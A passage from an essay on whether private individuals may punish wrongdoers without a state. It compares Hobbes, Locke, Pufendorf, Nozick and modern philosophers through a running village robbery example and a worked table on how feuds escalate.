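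Aquinas's argument assumes that somebody is in charge. Suppose the nearest physician is a month's walk away and a shepherd's leg has turned gangrenous. A neighbour who is good with a saw may surely take it off. If the analogy holds, then in a village with no public authority, anyone able to look after the common good might be allowed to do so, and Locke's view is close to this. But the shepherd can agree to lose his leg, and he loses it for his own good, whereas Ann has agreed to nothing and loses her month for other people's good. Aquinas's reasons rule out Cara's act in the village with a court, but they leave open whether everyone or nobody may do the ruler's job in the village without one.

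### A right left to the sovereign

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who held that natural right is only a liberty, made public authority part of the definition of punishment. In *Of Punishments, and Rewards*, chapter 28 of his *Leviathan* (1651), he defines punishment as an evil that a public authority inflicts on someone it has judged to have broken the law, in order to make people more willing to obey. Private revenge is therefore not punishment. Hobbes calls it an act of hostility, not punishment, when a ruler harms someone without a public hearing, beyond the penalty the law laid down, or for something that was legal at the time. He also considers a penalty smaller than the profit from the crime to be only a price. If Ann robbed Ben of twenty pounds and a court let her keep the money but fined her ten, she would still gain ten pounds.

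Hobbes next asks how anyone came to have a right to punish, and he denies that subjects gave it to their ruler. He argues that nobody can bind himself not to resist violence, so no subject can have given anyone the right to hurt him. Subjects do promise to help the ruler punish other people, but that promise does not give him a right to punish unless they already had one themselves.

Hobbes held that everyone in the state of nature had a right to do whatever he thought necessary to preserve himself, including killing anyone. When people set up a commonwealth, the subjects lay this right down and the sovereign keeps his, so the right to punish "was not given, but left to him". Similarly, if all the villagers but one agreed to give up their swords, the one who kept his would become far more powerful without being given anything.

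(The account fits a king better than a parliament. A king was there beforehand and had a natural right to keep. An assembly that the villagers create by their agreement did not exist in the state of nature, although its members did.)

Locke's account is closer to Hobbes's than its wording suggests, according to Pomona College's notes on the two philosophers. In the *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke writes that people who join a political society give up their power of punishing to the public. On the notes' reading, however, the state does not need anyone's permission to punish criminals, because the right to preserve mankind already permits it. Citizens only surrender their own liberty to punish, which makes the state's right exclusive, as in Hobbes. In both theories, citizens also promise to help.

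That reading seems right about the mechanics, but Hobbes and Locke describe different rights. A person in Hobbes's state of nature may hurt anyone, guilty or innocent, if he thinks his own safety requires it. His right becomes a right to punish only when a sovereign exercises it through laws and hearings. That sovereign starts with a right to do anything natural law does not forbid. In Locke's state of nature, Cara may hurt only wrongdoers, and only in proportion to what they did. She already has a right to punish, and when she hands it over, the magistrate gets a right with the same limits.

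Hobbes also argues, as Locke does not, that subjects authorise what their sovereign does, so the condemned person is in a sense the author of his own punishment. He therefore denies that a usurper can punish, since the people a usurper condemns never authorised him. The same reasoning would count against Cara, because Ann never authorised her to do anything.

### Pufendorf on war between equals

The German jurist Samuel Pufendorf started from the same natural equality as Locke but, unlike him, denied that punishment made sense without a legal order. *On the Duty of Man and Citizen* describes people in natural liberty as having no superior to whom they have submitted their will and judgment, so each decides for himself how to stay alive. Pufendorf defined punishment as an evil that someone imposes by authority and by force because of an earlier offence. A wound in battle is not a punishment,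 because nobody with authority over the wounded man ordered it. People who have no superior but God are therefore liable only to God's punishments.

A section heading in Pufendorf's *Of the Law of Nature and Nations* (1672) reads "In a Liberty of Nature no humane Punishment" ("humane" is the old spelling of "human"). Equals may still defend themselves and go to war, and anyone who does damage must repair it. If Ann attacks Ben with a knife, he may fight her, and if she has his savings, she owes them to him. But neither Ben nor a third party like Cara may punish her.

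On this view, Pufendorf can answer Locke's claim that the law of nature would be in vain if nobody could enforce it by saying that God enforces it. Human courts punish breaches of the law of nature only when a civil law backs it up, but offenders still face a divine court. Locke seems to have anticipated this answer, because he compares the law of nature with other laws that concern people "in this world". Pufendorf also weakens the answer himself. He says that most people are too depraved to be restrained by the usefulness of natural law or the fear of God, and he gives this as a reason for rulers to add their own penalties. If so, the threat of divine punishment does little to protect victims from people who don't fear God.

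Pufendorf has a better answer on the origin of the state's right. Grotius and Locke argued that a state can have no right to punish unless individuals had it first. Pufendorf thought that rulers acquired a further power when people set up authority among themselves for their common safety. Similarly, no member of a chess club can expel another on her own, but the club can, because the members set up rules that allow it. If courts work the same way, a public right to punish is no evidence that Cara ever had a private one.

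The comparison doesn't cover people who never joined. The raider who lands at night is under no rules he helped to make, and Pufendorf would presumably say the villagers are at war with him. That reply avoids Locke's argument from the punishment of foreigners only if war permits what the villagers want to do to the raider after they have caught him.

### Whether the view is more than a definition

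Someone who says that only public authorities punish may mean that Cara is wronging Ann, or only that what Cara is doing shouldn't be called punishment. The second claim is about the definition of a word, so it doesn't settle whether Cara should unlock the barn.

Hales and Aquinas mean the first. They call the private executioner a murderer, and they would say the same whatever he called himself.

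Hobbes would deny that Cara is punishing Ann in the first village, but he would not forbid her to lock Ann up, because in the state of nature Cara may do anything she thinks her own safety requires. Ann is worse off under Hobbes's description than under Locke's. For Hobbes, punishment requires a known law, a hearing and a guilty person, and punishing innocent subjects violates the law of nature. Hostility has none of these limits. "In declared hostility", he writes, "all infliction of evil is lawful". When subjects rebel, he allows the sovereign to take revenge even on their innocent descendants, as far as the fourth generation. If Cara is Ann's enemy and not her punisher, she may hold Ann for longer than a month and lock up Ann's sister as well.

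Pomona College's notes call it surprising that Hobbes, the defender of absolute government, insists on punishing criminals under the law, while Locke, the defender of natural rights, often describes them as enemies in a war. The notes suggest that this is because Hobbes thought criminals respond to incentives like everyone else, so a ruler can live with them by changing the incentives. Locke thought they knew what reason required and refused to do it, so he despaired of living with them. But this contrast holds only under a government, since where there is none, Locke, not Hobbes, insists that the punisher must keep within limits.

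Whether Pufendorf's version differs from Locke's in practice depends on when a war between equals has to stop. If Ben and his neighbours may go on using force until they are reasonably sure that Ann won't rob anyone else, they could hold her in the barn for a month as a prisoner of war. Pufendorf would then differ from Locke only in not calling this punishment. If they must instead let her go as soon as Ben has his money and she has put down her knife, Pufendorf forbids something that Locke allows. But his view then gives people without a government less protection, because it leaves them no deterrent beyond repayment.

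### Judging someone and ruling them

Anyone who claims that equals cannot punish one another must explain why punishing someone requires being above them. Grotius could accept this requirement and still allow private people to punish, because he thought that a crime puts the offender below everyone innocent of a similar crime. He accepted that two equally guilty people therefore may not punish each other, and cited the story in which Jesus tells the accusers of an adulterous woman that whoever is without sin should cast the first stone.

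Oddly, this means that if Cara committed a robbery of her own ten years ago, she could not lock Ann up, however good her evidence. Being a better person also seems to be the wrong kind of superiority, since the best-behaved woman in the village cannot give orders to the others. Pufendorf denied that the power to impose obligations comes from strength alone or from excellence of nature alone.

Locke does not need to rank people in this way. He grants in section 8 that by punishing "one man comes by a power over another", but adds that the power is neither absolute nor arbitrary. Cara gains a limited power over Ann because of one thing Ann did. They are otherwise still equals, and if Cara robs Ann next year, Ann will have the same power over her.

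Equality also does not stop people from judging one another. To take his savings back, Ben has to decide that Ann is the robber and act on that decision against her will. Equals condemn one another too. People complain when a friend breaks a confidence, and nobody takes the complaint as a claim to authority over the friend. So equals may use force on their own judgment, and they may condemn. Cara's month in the barn combines the two, and it is not obvious why the combination should require a rank that neither part requires alone.

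One possible reason is that someone has to decide how much punishment to impose. The force Ben needs to stop a knife depends on the knife, and the amount he may take back depends on what he lost. He and Ann may disagree about the facts, but the facts determine the answer in both cases. They don't determine that Ann's punishment for the robbery should last a month. Locke says that calm reason dictates what is proportionate, yet calm and reasonable people could choose anything from a week to three months. Cara has to pick one figure and make Ann live by it, and it is hard to see why her choice should count for more than Ann's. Punishing does then begin to look like ruling. Immanuel Kant later made a related worry, about one person's will binding another, central to his case against private enforcement.

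This is the best argument for the older view, but it doesn't prove that equals may never punish. If every reasonable estimate of what Ann should suffer is at least a week, Cara doesn't impose a personal preference on her by holding her for a week, so the objection applies only to the other three weeks.

### Calling it deterrent force

The Genevan jurist Jean-Jacques Burlamaqui (1694–1748) agreed with Locke. In *Of the power of the sovereign over the lives and fortunes of his subjects*, he admits that nobody in a state of nature punishes by authority, and that a criminal there might hide from his pursuers or fight them off. But he argues that the right to punish still exists, because the difficulty of exercising a right does not destroy it. He considers it "a matter of indifference" whether people call it a power to punish or a kind of right of war.

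If Cara calls her use of force deterrence instead of punishment, it must serve a future purpose. She must therefore let Ann go if holding her would protect nobody. Someone who thinks robbers deserve to suffer would regard this as a loss. The loss is small for Locke, at least on Tuckness's reading, because Locke's punishments aim only at reparation and restraint.

Deterrence alone does not protect the innocent, so a follower of Locke has to add that deterrent force may fall only on the guilty, only in proportion to the offence, and only after a careful look at the evidence. Once these limits are in place, Burlamaqui is right that little depends on whether we call this force punishment. Cara may still guard the barn even if, as Pufendorf holds, equals do not punish one another.

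Cara still cannot give Ann a duty to stay in the barn. Burlamaqui holds that a criminal does no wrong by running away from prison if she can easily force the doors. But once a court has examined her case and condemned her, and she has no way to escape, she is obliged to undergo her sentence and may not resist it violently. The first village has no court to put Ann under that obligation. If she breaks down the barn door on the tenth day, Cara may go after her, but Ann has no duty to serve the remaining twenty days.

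## Why people would hand the right to a government

In the first village everyone is free, nobody owes anybody obedience, and anyone may punish Ann, so Locke had to explain why people there would want a government. He answers in section 123 that these advantages are insecure, because everyone else has them too and most people are "no strict observers of equity and justice". The natural right to punish is part of the problem, because Locke thinks people use it so badly that they have good reason to give it up.

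### What the village lacks

In section 13 of the *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke expects readers to object that it is unreasonable for people to judge their own cases, because self-love makes them partial to themselves and their friends, while anger and revenge make them punish others too harshly. Locke agrees, and adds that a man unjust enough to injure his brother will scarcely be just enough to condemn himself for it. But he doesn't take this as a reason to deny the right to punish. A defendant may likewise have the right to argue her own case in court and still be foolish to do without a lawyer.

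Locke names three things that the state of nature lacks (sections 124 to 126): a settled and known law, an impartial judge with authority to apply it, and enough power to carry out the sentence. He thinks the law of nature is plain to anyone who studies it, but people with something at stake refuse to see that it applies to them. Ann may agree that robbery is wrong but insist that Ben owed her the money. Locke also thinks people are vengeful in their own cases and negligent in other people's. Ben will probably want to punish Ann too harshly, and his neighbours may not bother to punish her at all. This is awkward for a doctrine that lets any stranger punish, since strangers like Cara lack Ben's bias but usually lack his motive too. Even a fair sentence can't be carried out if Ann has enough armed friends to resist it.

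In *The Essential John Locke*, Mack adds honest disagreement to these reasons. Locke thought that people with few possessions had little to quarrel about, and Mack argues that money changed this by multiplying the kinds of property people could own and the ways they could interfere with each other. In one of his examples, Bea irrigates new land and draws so much water from a stream that Abe's watermill, further down, stops turning. It isn't obvious whether Bea has violated Abe's rights. Each could sincerely believe that the other was the aggressor, and so feel entitled to punish. Locke says in section 128 that without corrupt people, nobody would need to form separate political societies. Mack's example suggests that he was too optimistic, because well-meaning people would also need a court to settle disputes like this one.

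### How a robbery becomes a feud

A small bias can make retaliation escalate even when each side means only to get even. Suppose that Ann's robbery did 10 points of harm, and that both families overrate injuries to themselves by 20 per cent. Ben's family count the robbery as 12 points and do 12 points of harm to Ann in return. Ann's family count that as 14.4 and do 14.4 points of harm in reply. After *n* replies the latest harm is 10 × 1.2ⁿ, so the sixth reply does 29.9 points of harm, nearly three times as much as the robbery.

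The result changes a good deal if the families behave differently or if a judge steps in.

| | Harm done by the last reply or sentence | Total harm, including the robbery |
|---|---|---|
| Both families overrate by 20% and repay in full, six replies | 29.9 | 129 |
| Both overrate by 10% and repay in full, six replies | 17.7 | 95 |
| Neither overrates, but both repay in full, six replies | 10 | 70 |
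| Both overrate by 20% and repay four-fifths of what they think they suffered, six replies | 7.8 | 62 |
| A judge who overrates by 20% sentences Ann, and nobody may reply | 12 | 22 |
| A fair judge sentences Ann, and nobody may reply | 10 | 20 |

A common judge measures the harm without either family's bias, and his ruling ends the dispute. In this example, ending the dispute matters much more. Removing the bias but letting the families keep retaliating reduces the total from 129 to 70, while a judge as biased as Ben's family reduces it to 22, as long as nobody may retaliate after his ruling. He needs the power to enforce that ruling, which is third on Locke's list, because otherwise Ann's family will treat him as another enemy.

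The feud grows only if the factor by which each side overrates its injuries, multiplied by the share of the perceived injury it repays, is more than one. If people overrate their injuries by 20 per cent but repay only four fifths of what they perceive, the feud will fade (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96). The example also assumes that nobody gets tired, moves away or accepts compensation, and that both families are strong enough to keep hitting back.

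Locke would most question the assumption that Ann's family treat her punishment as a new injury, because he thinks a proportionate punishment wrongs no one. If her family accepted that she deserved 10 points, they would respond only to the extra 2, and the quarrel would soon end. But they would have to agree that the robbery deserved 10, and people who overrate the harm done to them probably also underrate the harm they do.

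### What the villagers give up

Locke says that people in the state of nature have the power to do whatever they think fit, within the law of nature, to preserve themselves and others, and the power to punish crimes against that law (section 128). When they join a political society, they give up the first power to be regulated by laws, as far as their own safety and that of the rest of the society requires (section 129). Each person "wholly gives up" the second power and also promises his strength to help the government enforce its laws (section 130). Cara therefore has to help the second village's constable bring Ann in if he calls on her.

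The villagers hand this power to the community, not directly to a ruler. Each person must agree to join, and after that the majority decides. Locke compares the community to a body, which has to move one way and goes where the greater force carries it. A society that needed everyone to agree on each decision would fall apart at once, since illness and business alone would keep some people away from the meeting. So if a hundred villagers form a community and ninety vote to appoint a constable, the ten who voted against him have also given up their right to punish.

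In return they get an umpire who applies the same standing rules to everyone. Locke says in section 88 that the commonwealth's judgments are the citizen's own, because he or his representative made them. That comes close to Hobbes's idea that subjects authorise what their sovereign does.

Locke never explains at length why people should surrender all of one power and only part of the other. Tunick (2014), in *John Locke and the right to bear arms*, suggests some reasons on his behalf. Private punishment may fail to express an authoritative public judgment, and without coordination among the punishers, nobody can be sure that an offender gets the right amount of punishment. Private defence need not interfere with policing in the same way. The feud suggests another reason. Defence ends once Ann drops her knife, but punishment ends only when someone decides it has been enough, and people may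 disagree about when that is if they all keep the right to decide.

Locke qualifies the word "wholly", however. In section 87 he says that people resign their power to the community in all cases where they can appeal to its law for protection, and he repeats the condition in section 88. They therefore give up all of their power to punish, but only where they can turn to a magistrate. Much of the case for vigilantes in failing states depends on that condition.

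### What they keep

Locke uses the example of a thief to show what part of the right people keep under a government. If a thief has already stolen everything I own, I may harm him only through the law. If he attacks me on the road to take just my horse or my coat, I may kill him, even though I would lose far less. Locke's reason in section 19 is that the attacker "allows not time to appeal to our common judge", and a court cannot give anyone his life back. He adds in section 18 that I have no reason to think someone who uses force to get me into his power would stop at taking my coat.

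This permission ends when the attack does. Locke says in section 20 that the state of war between members of a society ends when the force ends, because the law can then deal with what happened and prevent further harm. In the second village, Ben may fight Ann on the road, but the next morning he has to go to the constable.

The law may also limit how Ben fights. Tunick argues against American writers who cite Locke in support of a natural right to own guns. He reads Locke as saying that people keep some right to defend themselves, but that a government may restrict the means, including weapons, through properly enacted laws that serve the public good. That fits section 129 well, though a law that left Ben no effective way to defend himself would be hard to reconcile with Locke's reason for letting him fight.

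People also keep a right to resist a government that turns on them. Locke regards political power as a trust, and Mack quotes section 149, in which the community always keeps the power to save itself from the designs of anyone, "even of their legislators". If courts openly twist the law to protect violent men, Locke says, they make war on the victims, whose only remedy is an "appeal to heaven", meaning that the victims may fight and leave God to judge who was right. But a right to resist the government doesn't give people back the power to punish ordinary criminals. If the king's soldiers come to seize Ben's farm illegally, he may be entitled to fight them, but a working court could still try Ann for the robbery.

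### A ruler who judges his own quarrels

The harm done by feuds might seem to support Hobbes's case for an absolute ruler. If a final decision matters more than a fair one, the villagers could hand all their power to one man, let nobody contradict him, and be better off than before.

Locke answers in section 13 that absolute monarchs "are but men". If partial judges make the state of nature intolerable, it hardly helps to give one of them command of many people and forbid anyone to question him. In the state of nature nobody has to submit to another person's unjust will, and whoever judges badly answers for it to the rest of mankind. In section 93, as Mack quotes it, Locke compares people who accept an absolute ruler to people who guard against polecats and foxes but "think it safety, to be devoured by lions".

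A defender of Hobbes can reply that the king has no stake in most disputes, so he may be impartial between Ann and Ben. Locke can accept this. He claims in section 90 that an absolute prince remains in the state of nature with respect to his subjects, since nobody can decide a dispute between him and them. If the king takes Ben's field, Ben has no court to go to.

In the example, a judge who overrated an offence by 20 per cent did little damage, but nothing limits a king's bias to 20 per cent. Ann's family might restrain themselves because they fear retaliation from Ben's family, whereas a king who fears nobody could treat an insult as treason. He also has many more quarrels than a farmer, because he taxes, conscripts and grants land.

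Locke's remedy is to give the power of making laws to an assembly whose members have to obey them. He writes in section 94 that nobody in civil society can be exempt from its laws. Mack thinks Locke badly underestimated how easily legislators can write rules that look general but benefit themselves and their friends, or collude with the people who enforce them. He also points out that Locke lists a legislative and an executive power but no separate judicial one, which is odd for someone whose main complaint about the state of nature is that it lacks an impartial judge. Mack's explanation is that Locke thought all human law came from legislation, so judges had only to apply it. But if the judges answer to the executive, a citizen with a grievance against the government is still partly in the position of Ben with the king, and Locke's constitution differs from an absolute monarchy only in degree,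 though perhaps a very large one.

### Whether anyone agreed

So far Locke has shown that the villagers would be sensible to hand over the right. He also has to show that they have done it, because he says in section 95 that nobody can come under another's political power "without his own consent". Some philosophers rely instead on the weaker claim that people would agree if they were reasonable. Practical Ethics' *So what if I would agree?* (2013) questions why that should matter. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient because the patient would agree, but Cara is awake, so the constable could ask for her actual consent.

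Locke cites Rome and Venice as governments that began when free and equal people united. He thinks most governments are older than their records, so it's no surprise that few records of such agreements survive. Nobody supposes that the soldiers of Xerxes were never children because we hear little about them before they were men. He concedes in section 105 that early governments were usually in the hands of one man, often a father whose children were used to obeying him, but he counts their acquiescence as a kind of consent. He also admits that arguments from what has been to what ought to be have "no great force". Even if everyone in Venice agreed in the fifth century, we still wouldn't know whether a Venetian born in the seventeenth had given up her power to punish.

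A. John Simmons accepts Locke's natural right to punish but draws a conclusion Locke wanted to avoid, that states have no monopoly on that right. According to Mendlow's *On the State's Exclusive Right to Punish* (2022), Simmons argues that a state's right to punish would be exclusive only if all its citizens had voluntarily transferred their own rights to it, and no existing political community meets that condition. People start with a right to punish and can lose it only by giving it up or through their own wrongdoing. Few of them ever gave it up, so most still have it.

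This would mean that Cara kept her permission to punish Ann when the constable arrived in the second village, unless she agreed to give it up. But the constable has the natural right too, and may punish Ann if he gets there first. Cara also needs good evidence, and if the court is better than she is at finding out what happened, she should usually leave Ann to the court. Still, the court couldn't complain merely because Cara had acted without its permission.

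Locke usually appeals to tacit consent, which he thinks even a traveller on the highway gives. Tunick reads him as holding that everyone who lives under a political society gives up the power to punish by doing so. In a later chapter of his book, published by the Fraser Institute (2022), Mack warns that people who appeal to tacit consent may end up treating the mere lack of express agreement as evidence of tacit agreement.

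In *The Problem of Political Authority*, the American philosopher Michael Huemer (2013) sets four conditions for a valid agreement. First, there must be a reasonable way to opt out, but Cara was born in the second village and would have to leave her home to do so. Second, an explicit refusal must override any supposed implicit acceptance, but if Cara announced every morning that she did not consent, the constable would still arrest her for locking up Ann. Third, an action can signal agreement only if the person believed she could have avoided the arrangement by not doing it. Cara knows the constable would treat her the same whether or not she used the road, so using it doesn't signal agreement. Fourth, the obligations must be mutual and conditional. Huemer says that states officially renounce any obligations to individuals, so this condition fails too.

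These conditions are demanding, but people apply them to ordinary contracts without finding them so. A shopkeeper, for example, couldn't bill everyone who lives on the street just because they hadn't moved away.

Layman (2014), in *John Locke's Republicanism*, finds two ideas of consent in Locke. The familiar one is a separate act of agreement that must come before any authority is legitimate, and he agrees that it is almost entirely unsuccessful. The other treats consent as part of participating in politics, and he thinks it better explains how people can live under a government without being subject to someone's arbitrary will. If Cara votes, sits on juries and helped to choose the constable, it would be strange for her to say that the court had nothing to do with her.

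Layman's reply works for only some citizens. A hermit who never votes has not taken part, and someone who votes against every candidate who supports the court may be trying to limit a power she rejects. Simmons needs only a few such people to deny that the state has a complete monopoly. The reply also changes why consent matters. If consent matters because it protects people from arbitrary power, a government might be legitimate because it protects them, and whether each of them agreed would matter less.

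### Wellman's monopoly without consent

The philosopher Christopher Heath Wellman answers Simmons more directly. Mendlow says Wellman, who also bases punishment on forfeiture, builds on Simmons's Lockean starting point but rejects the anarchist conclusion. In a chapter on who may punish, Wellman grants that if anyone has an exclusive right to punish a wrongdoer, it is presumably the victim. He still argues that the state violates nobody's rights by claiming a monopoly on punishing, because only the state can adequately achieve the aims that make a system of punishment worth having.

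By analogy, anyone on a beach may swim out to rescue a drowning man. If a trained lifeguard already has hold of him, other swimmers who try to take over will only get in the way, and the lifeguard may order them back even though they never agreed to obey her. They were allowed to rescue him because he needed rescuing, and that doesn't entitle them to be the ones who do it.

The distinction between a permission and a claim can support Wellman's view in the same way. Simmons's objection requires Cara to have a claim that the court let her punish Ann. Locke's argument gives her only a permission, justified by the safety of other people. If a working court protects them better than she can, it is hard to see what complaint she has when the constable unlocks the barn and takes Ann to trial. This seems to be the best answer to Simmons, and it doesn't require anyone's consent.

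If being better at punishment is enough to justify a monopoly, a neighbouring country with better judges than the village could apparently march in and take over its court. Locke's requirement of consent would rule this out, but Wellman needs another reason to reject it. He can say that a court need only be adequate, so a better one elsewhere gives nobody a right to replace it. But then the monopoly lasts only as long as the court is adequate. Müller accepts a similar condition, holding that when a state fails to protect its people's basic human rights, the right to punish those who violate them returns to everyone.

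Unlocking the barn is also easier to justify than punishing Cara for having locked it. Cara used force only on Ann, who we are assuming had lost her right against it. If the court now sends Cara to prison, it has to explain whom she wronged. It could say that Cara put Ann at risk by relying on her own judgment, but that argument depends on what Ann was owed, which Wellman's point about the state's abilities doesn't establish.

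### Punishments nobody handed over

The legal philosopher Douglas Husak thinks the search for a monopoly is a mistake. As Mendlow reports his view, schools, sports leagues, employers and parents all punish people, sometimes for things that are also crimes, so the state can't be the only body entitled to do it. On his account, anyone may impose a stigmatising penalty on those who wrong them, and the state may punish crimes because they wrong the whole community. The state would then be punishing Ann in its own right, as one of her victims, and nobody would need to have transferred a right to it.

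Mendlow doubts that being a victim of a crime would entitle the state to punish the wrong done to another victim. Suppose you maliciously run another driver off the road, and she breaks her arm when her car hits my mailbox. I may penalise you for the mailbox, but it is doubtful that I may also penalise you for her arm. If the state were only another victim of Ann's robbery, it could punish her for frightening the community but perhaps not for robbing Ben. Locke's account avoids this problem because the right people hand over is already a right to punish wrongs against strangers.

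Mendlow proposes a narrower state monopoly on punishment. Private people may punish in ways that don't intrude on anything protected by a moral right. Cara may shun Ann and refuse to trade with her, since Ann has no right to Cara's company or trade. A sports league may fine a player who joined freely, because he accepted that risk by joining. But within a functioning society, only the state may fine or imprison people against their will as punishment, with a possible exception for parents. This view fits most people's reactions to the second village better than a monopoly on all punishment would, but it describes which punishments are reserved for the state more than it explains why they are. Mendlow calls it a conjecture and takes no position on what people may do where there is no state.

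### The vigilante who sends a bill

University of Colorado Boulder's *The 'moral illusion' of governmental authority* (2011) describes a story that Huemer, who teaches there, tells his students. Nobody is doing anything about crime in a neighbourhood, so one resident hunts down the criminals and locks them in his basement. He later visits his neighbours to collect money for the service. In the version quoted in C4SS's *Political Authority with a Good Sense of Huemer (Part 1 of 2)*, the bill is $100 for the month. The vigilante points to the pistol at his hip and explains that if a neighbour doesn't pay, he will have to label him a criminal and confine him with the vandals.

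Most people find it outrageous when a private person locks up criminals and makes everyone else pay for it, and Huemer asks why they don't feel the same when governments do this. In an essay for Cato Unbound, Huemer (2013) makes a similar comparison about forced labor. People call it slavery when a private person forces someone to work for him, but they may call it conscription or jury duty when a government does it. He thinks people judge the two differently because they believe governments have a special authority, and he argues that no government has it.

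The fact that a vigilante breaks the law and a government doesn't may not by itself make a moral difference, because, as the textbook chapter *Against Prisons and Taxes* points out, plenty of illegal things are not immoral. It is also not enough that governments ask more politely. The chapter imagines a bureaucratic vigilante called Jasmine who emails her neighbours a bill for $50, due on 15 April, and grants automatic extensions for a small charge, but will still come for those who never pay.

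A follower of Locke should first separate the vigilante's two activities. Jailing the vandals may be permissible, at least if there is no court, since they have forfeited some of their protection. The neighbour who won't pay has done nothing to lose his. Much of the outrage is about the bill, so the story is a better argument against taxes than against private punishment. (Huemer himself allows taxation if voluntary ways of paying for government prove unworkable.)

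Suppose a vigilante who jails people in his basement starts publishing his rules in advance. He then lets someone else decide who is guilty, and the accused can call witnesses and appeal. He can be jailed himself if he breaks the rules, and his neighbours can dismiss him every four years. With each change he looks less like a vigilante, and by the end he is more or less a sheriff. Most of these changes are Locke's remedies for the state of nature, and all of them concern how the man acts. So people may have a good reason to judge governments and vigilantes differently even if governments have no mysterious authority. Huemer is right that this won't defend every government, because some judge in secret and can't be dismissed.

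His harder objection is that arguments from good results cannot explain why others may not do the same things as the state. If a second sheriff set up at the other end of the neighbourhood with equally good rules, judges and appeals, the first could not claim a monopoly on the grounds that his own procedures were fair. The feud suggests why the neighbours might still want only one sheriff. If one court convicts Ann and the other decides that her month in the basement was a kidnapping, each will send its officers after people the other protects. The two courts will then have to agree on which of them has final authority, or fight until one of them has it.

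## Nozick's route to a monopoly without a contract

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick (1938–2002) argued that rival enforcers like these two sheriffs would turn into something like a single state, even if nobody agreed to create one. He starts from Locke's state of nature, where anyone may punish, and tries to show how a monopoly could arise without violating anybody's rights.

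Nozick was answering the economist Murray Rothbard, who wanted no state at all. Mack's essay, also called *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, describes a long conversation between the two men in the late 1960s. Rothbard argued that even a state that only protected people's rights would have to violate the rights of honest competitors by suppressing them. Cara could make the same complaint if a court jailed her for carefully punishing a guilty robber.

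### How one association comes to dominate

Nozick thinks that before turning to government, as Locke did, we should ask how far people could solve the problems of the state of nature by private agreement. Ben and his neighbours might begin by promising to come whenever one of them calls for help. But then everyone is always on call, and a quarrelsome member can drag the others into a fight just by saying that someone has wronged him. So people would start paying a protective association to do the work. The association could discourage private revenge without forbidding it, by refusing to protect clients who took revenge if the other side retaliated.

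Suppose Ann and Ben belong to different associations in the same area, and Ben's convicts Ann while hers acquits her. Nozick considers three possible results. One association may keep winning the fights, so that the other's clients desert it. Each may win near its own headquarters, so that people move house or change associations until each has its own territory. Or the two may be evenly matched and set up a court of appeal to avoid more fighting. In each case, nearly everyone in an area ends up under one system for settling disputes. Nozick thinks protection differs from most goods because its value depends on how strong other people's protection is, and even the second-strongest association may lose every fight that matters.

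People who disliked states might try to prevent one by refusing to join a protective association. Nozick uses a game to explain why they would probably fail. Two people can each stay out of any association, or join one and try to stop the other from joining. If only one joins, she gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both join, they get 5 each. If both stay out, they get, say, 7 each. Each does better by joining, whatever the other does, so both join and get 5, although both would have preferred 7.

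In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Eric Mack doubts that a court of appeal would produce a monopoly. The associations that share it could still compete for clients on price and on the kind of protection they offer, and a group of competing firms is not obviously a state. This objection matters less for punishment than for other services, because Ann needs one final verdict, and a shared court can give her one no matter how many firms provide guards.

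### The people who never joined

Suppose ninety of the hundred villagers, including Ann, now belong to one association. Ben and Cara are among the ten who don't, whom Nozick calls independents. Locke held that nobody may be forced into a political society, so independents still have all their natural rights. Ann robs Ben, and Cara prepares the barn.

Nozick's view of rights makes it hard for him to justify stopping Cara. He holds that people create no new rights by combining, so an association has only the rights that its clients had as individuals and passed on to it. If Ann had no right to stop Cara, her association has none either.

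Nozick also rejects an easier argument, based on the principle of fairness that he takes from the philosophers Herbert Hart and John Rawls. Under this principle, people who benefit when others restrain themselves owe them the same restraint. Cara sleeps more safely because ninety neighbours leave punishment to the association, so perhaps she must leave it to the association too. Nozick replies by imagining a neighbourhood that sets up a public address system and assigns each resident one day to play records and tell stories. Your turn comes after 138 days, during which you have sometimes enjoyed listening. Nozick thinks you needn't give up your day, because other people can't place you under an obligation by giving you things you never asked for.

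Safety from feuds is worth far more than a few records, so the example is not decisive. Nozick allows that someone might find a better version of the principle, but he doubts that people could use it to force others to cooperate without their consent.

### A right to see the evidence

Nozick's own argument relies on a procedural right. He holds that everyone may resist punishment by an unreliable or unfair method, and may also resist until enough information is available to show that the method is reliable and fair. Ann can pass this right to her association, which may then keep Cara away from her.

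Cara weighed the evidence carefully, but only to her own satisfaction. Nozick would also require her to tell Ann or the public how she reached her verdict. If she questioned the witnesses separately and listened to Dan, who thinks he saw Ann elsewhere that evening, her method may be good enough. If it is, Ann has no right to punish her for using it, though if Ann is innocent she may still resist the verdict. If Cara consulted tea leaves, anyone may stop her, even if she does this only once every ten years and frightens nobody.

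It's harder to say how reliable a method has to be. Nozick points out that a rule against ever punishing an innocent person would rule out punishment altogether, since every method produces some mistakes. And anyone can punish fewer innocent people by making a method less likely to punish the guilty. Suppose Cara convicts 10 of every 100 innocent suspects and 80 of every 100 guilty ones. If she then draws lots and punishes only a tenth of those she convicts, she punishes 1 of every 100 innocent suspects, but only 8 of every 100 guilty ones.

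Nozick suggests that each person would want the safeguards that minimise her own total risk of being punished unjustly or robbed. People will disagree about which safeguards those are, because a man with many enemies may fear false accusations more than robbers, while a shopkeeper may fear robbers more. Nozick concludes that people in a state of nature must tolerate methods that are only a little riskier than their own, but may forbid those that are much riskier. Cara could therefore be a somewhat worse judge than the association and still be entitled to go ahead.

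The association can't require her to get its approval first, either. If Ann could punish anyone whose method she hadn't approved, she could escape all punishment by approving no method. Ann therefore has no such right, and she can't give it to her association. The association may still publish a list of methods it trusts, and Nozick remarks that it would take a brave person to use one that wasn't on it.

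### A punisher who happens to be right

Now suppose Cara only guessed that Ann robbed Ben, and was right. An innocent person could clearly resist her. But Ann knows she is guilty, so it is hard to say what she would be defending herself against. Nozick asks whether it could be "too high a probability of a punishment he deserves".

Part of his answer is that the association, unlike Ann, doesn't know whether she committed the robbery. It may hold Cara off while it investigates. If it finds that Ann did it, it must let the punishment go ahead and compensate Cara for any disadvantage the delay caused her. It can recover this money from Ann if she claimed to be innocent, which gives guilty clients a reason not to lie.

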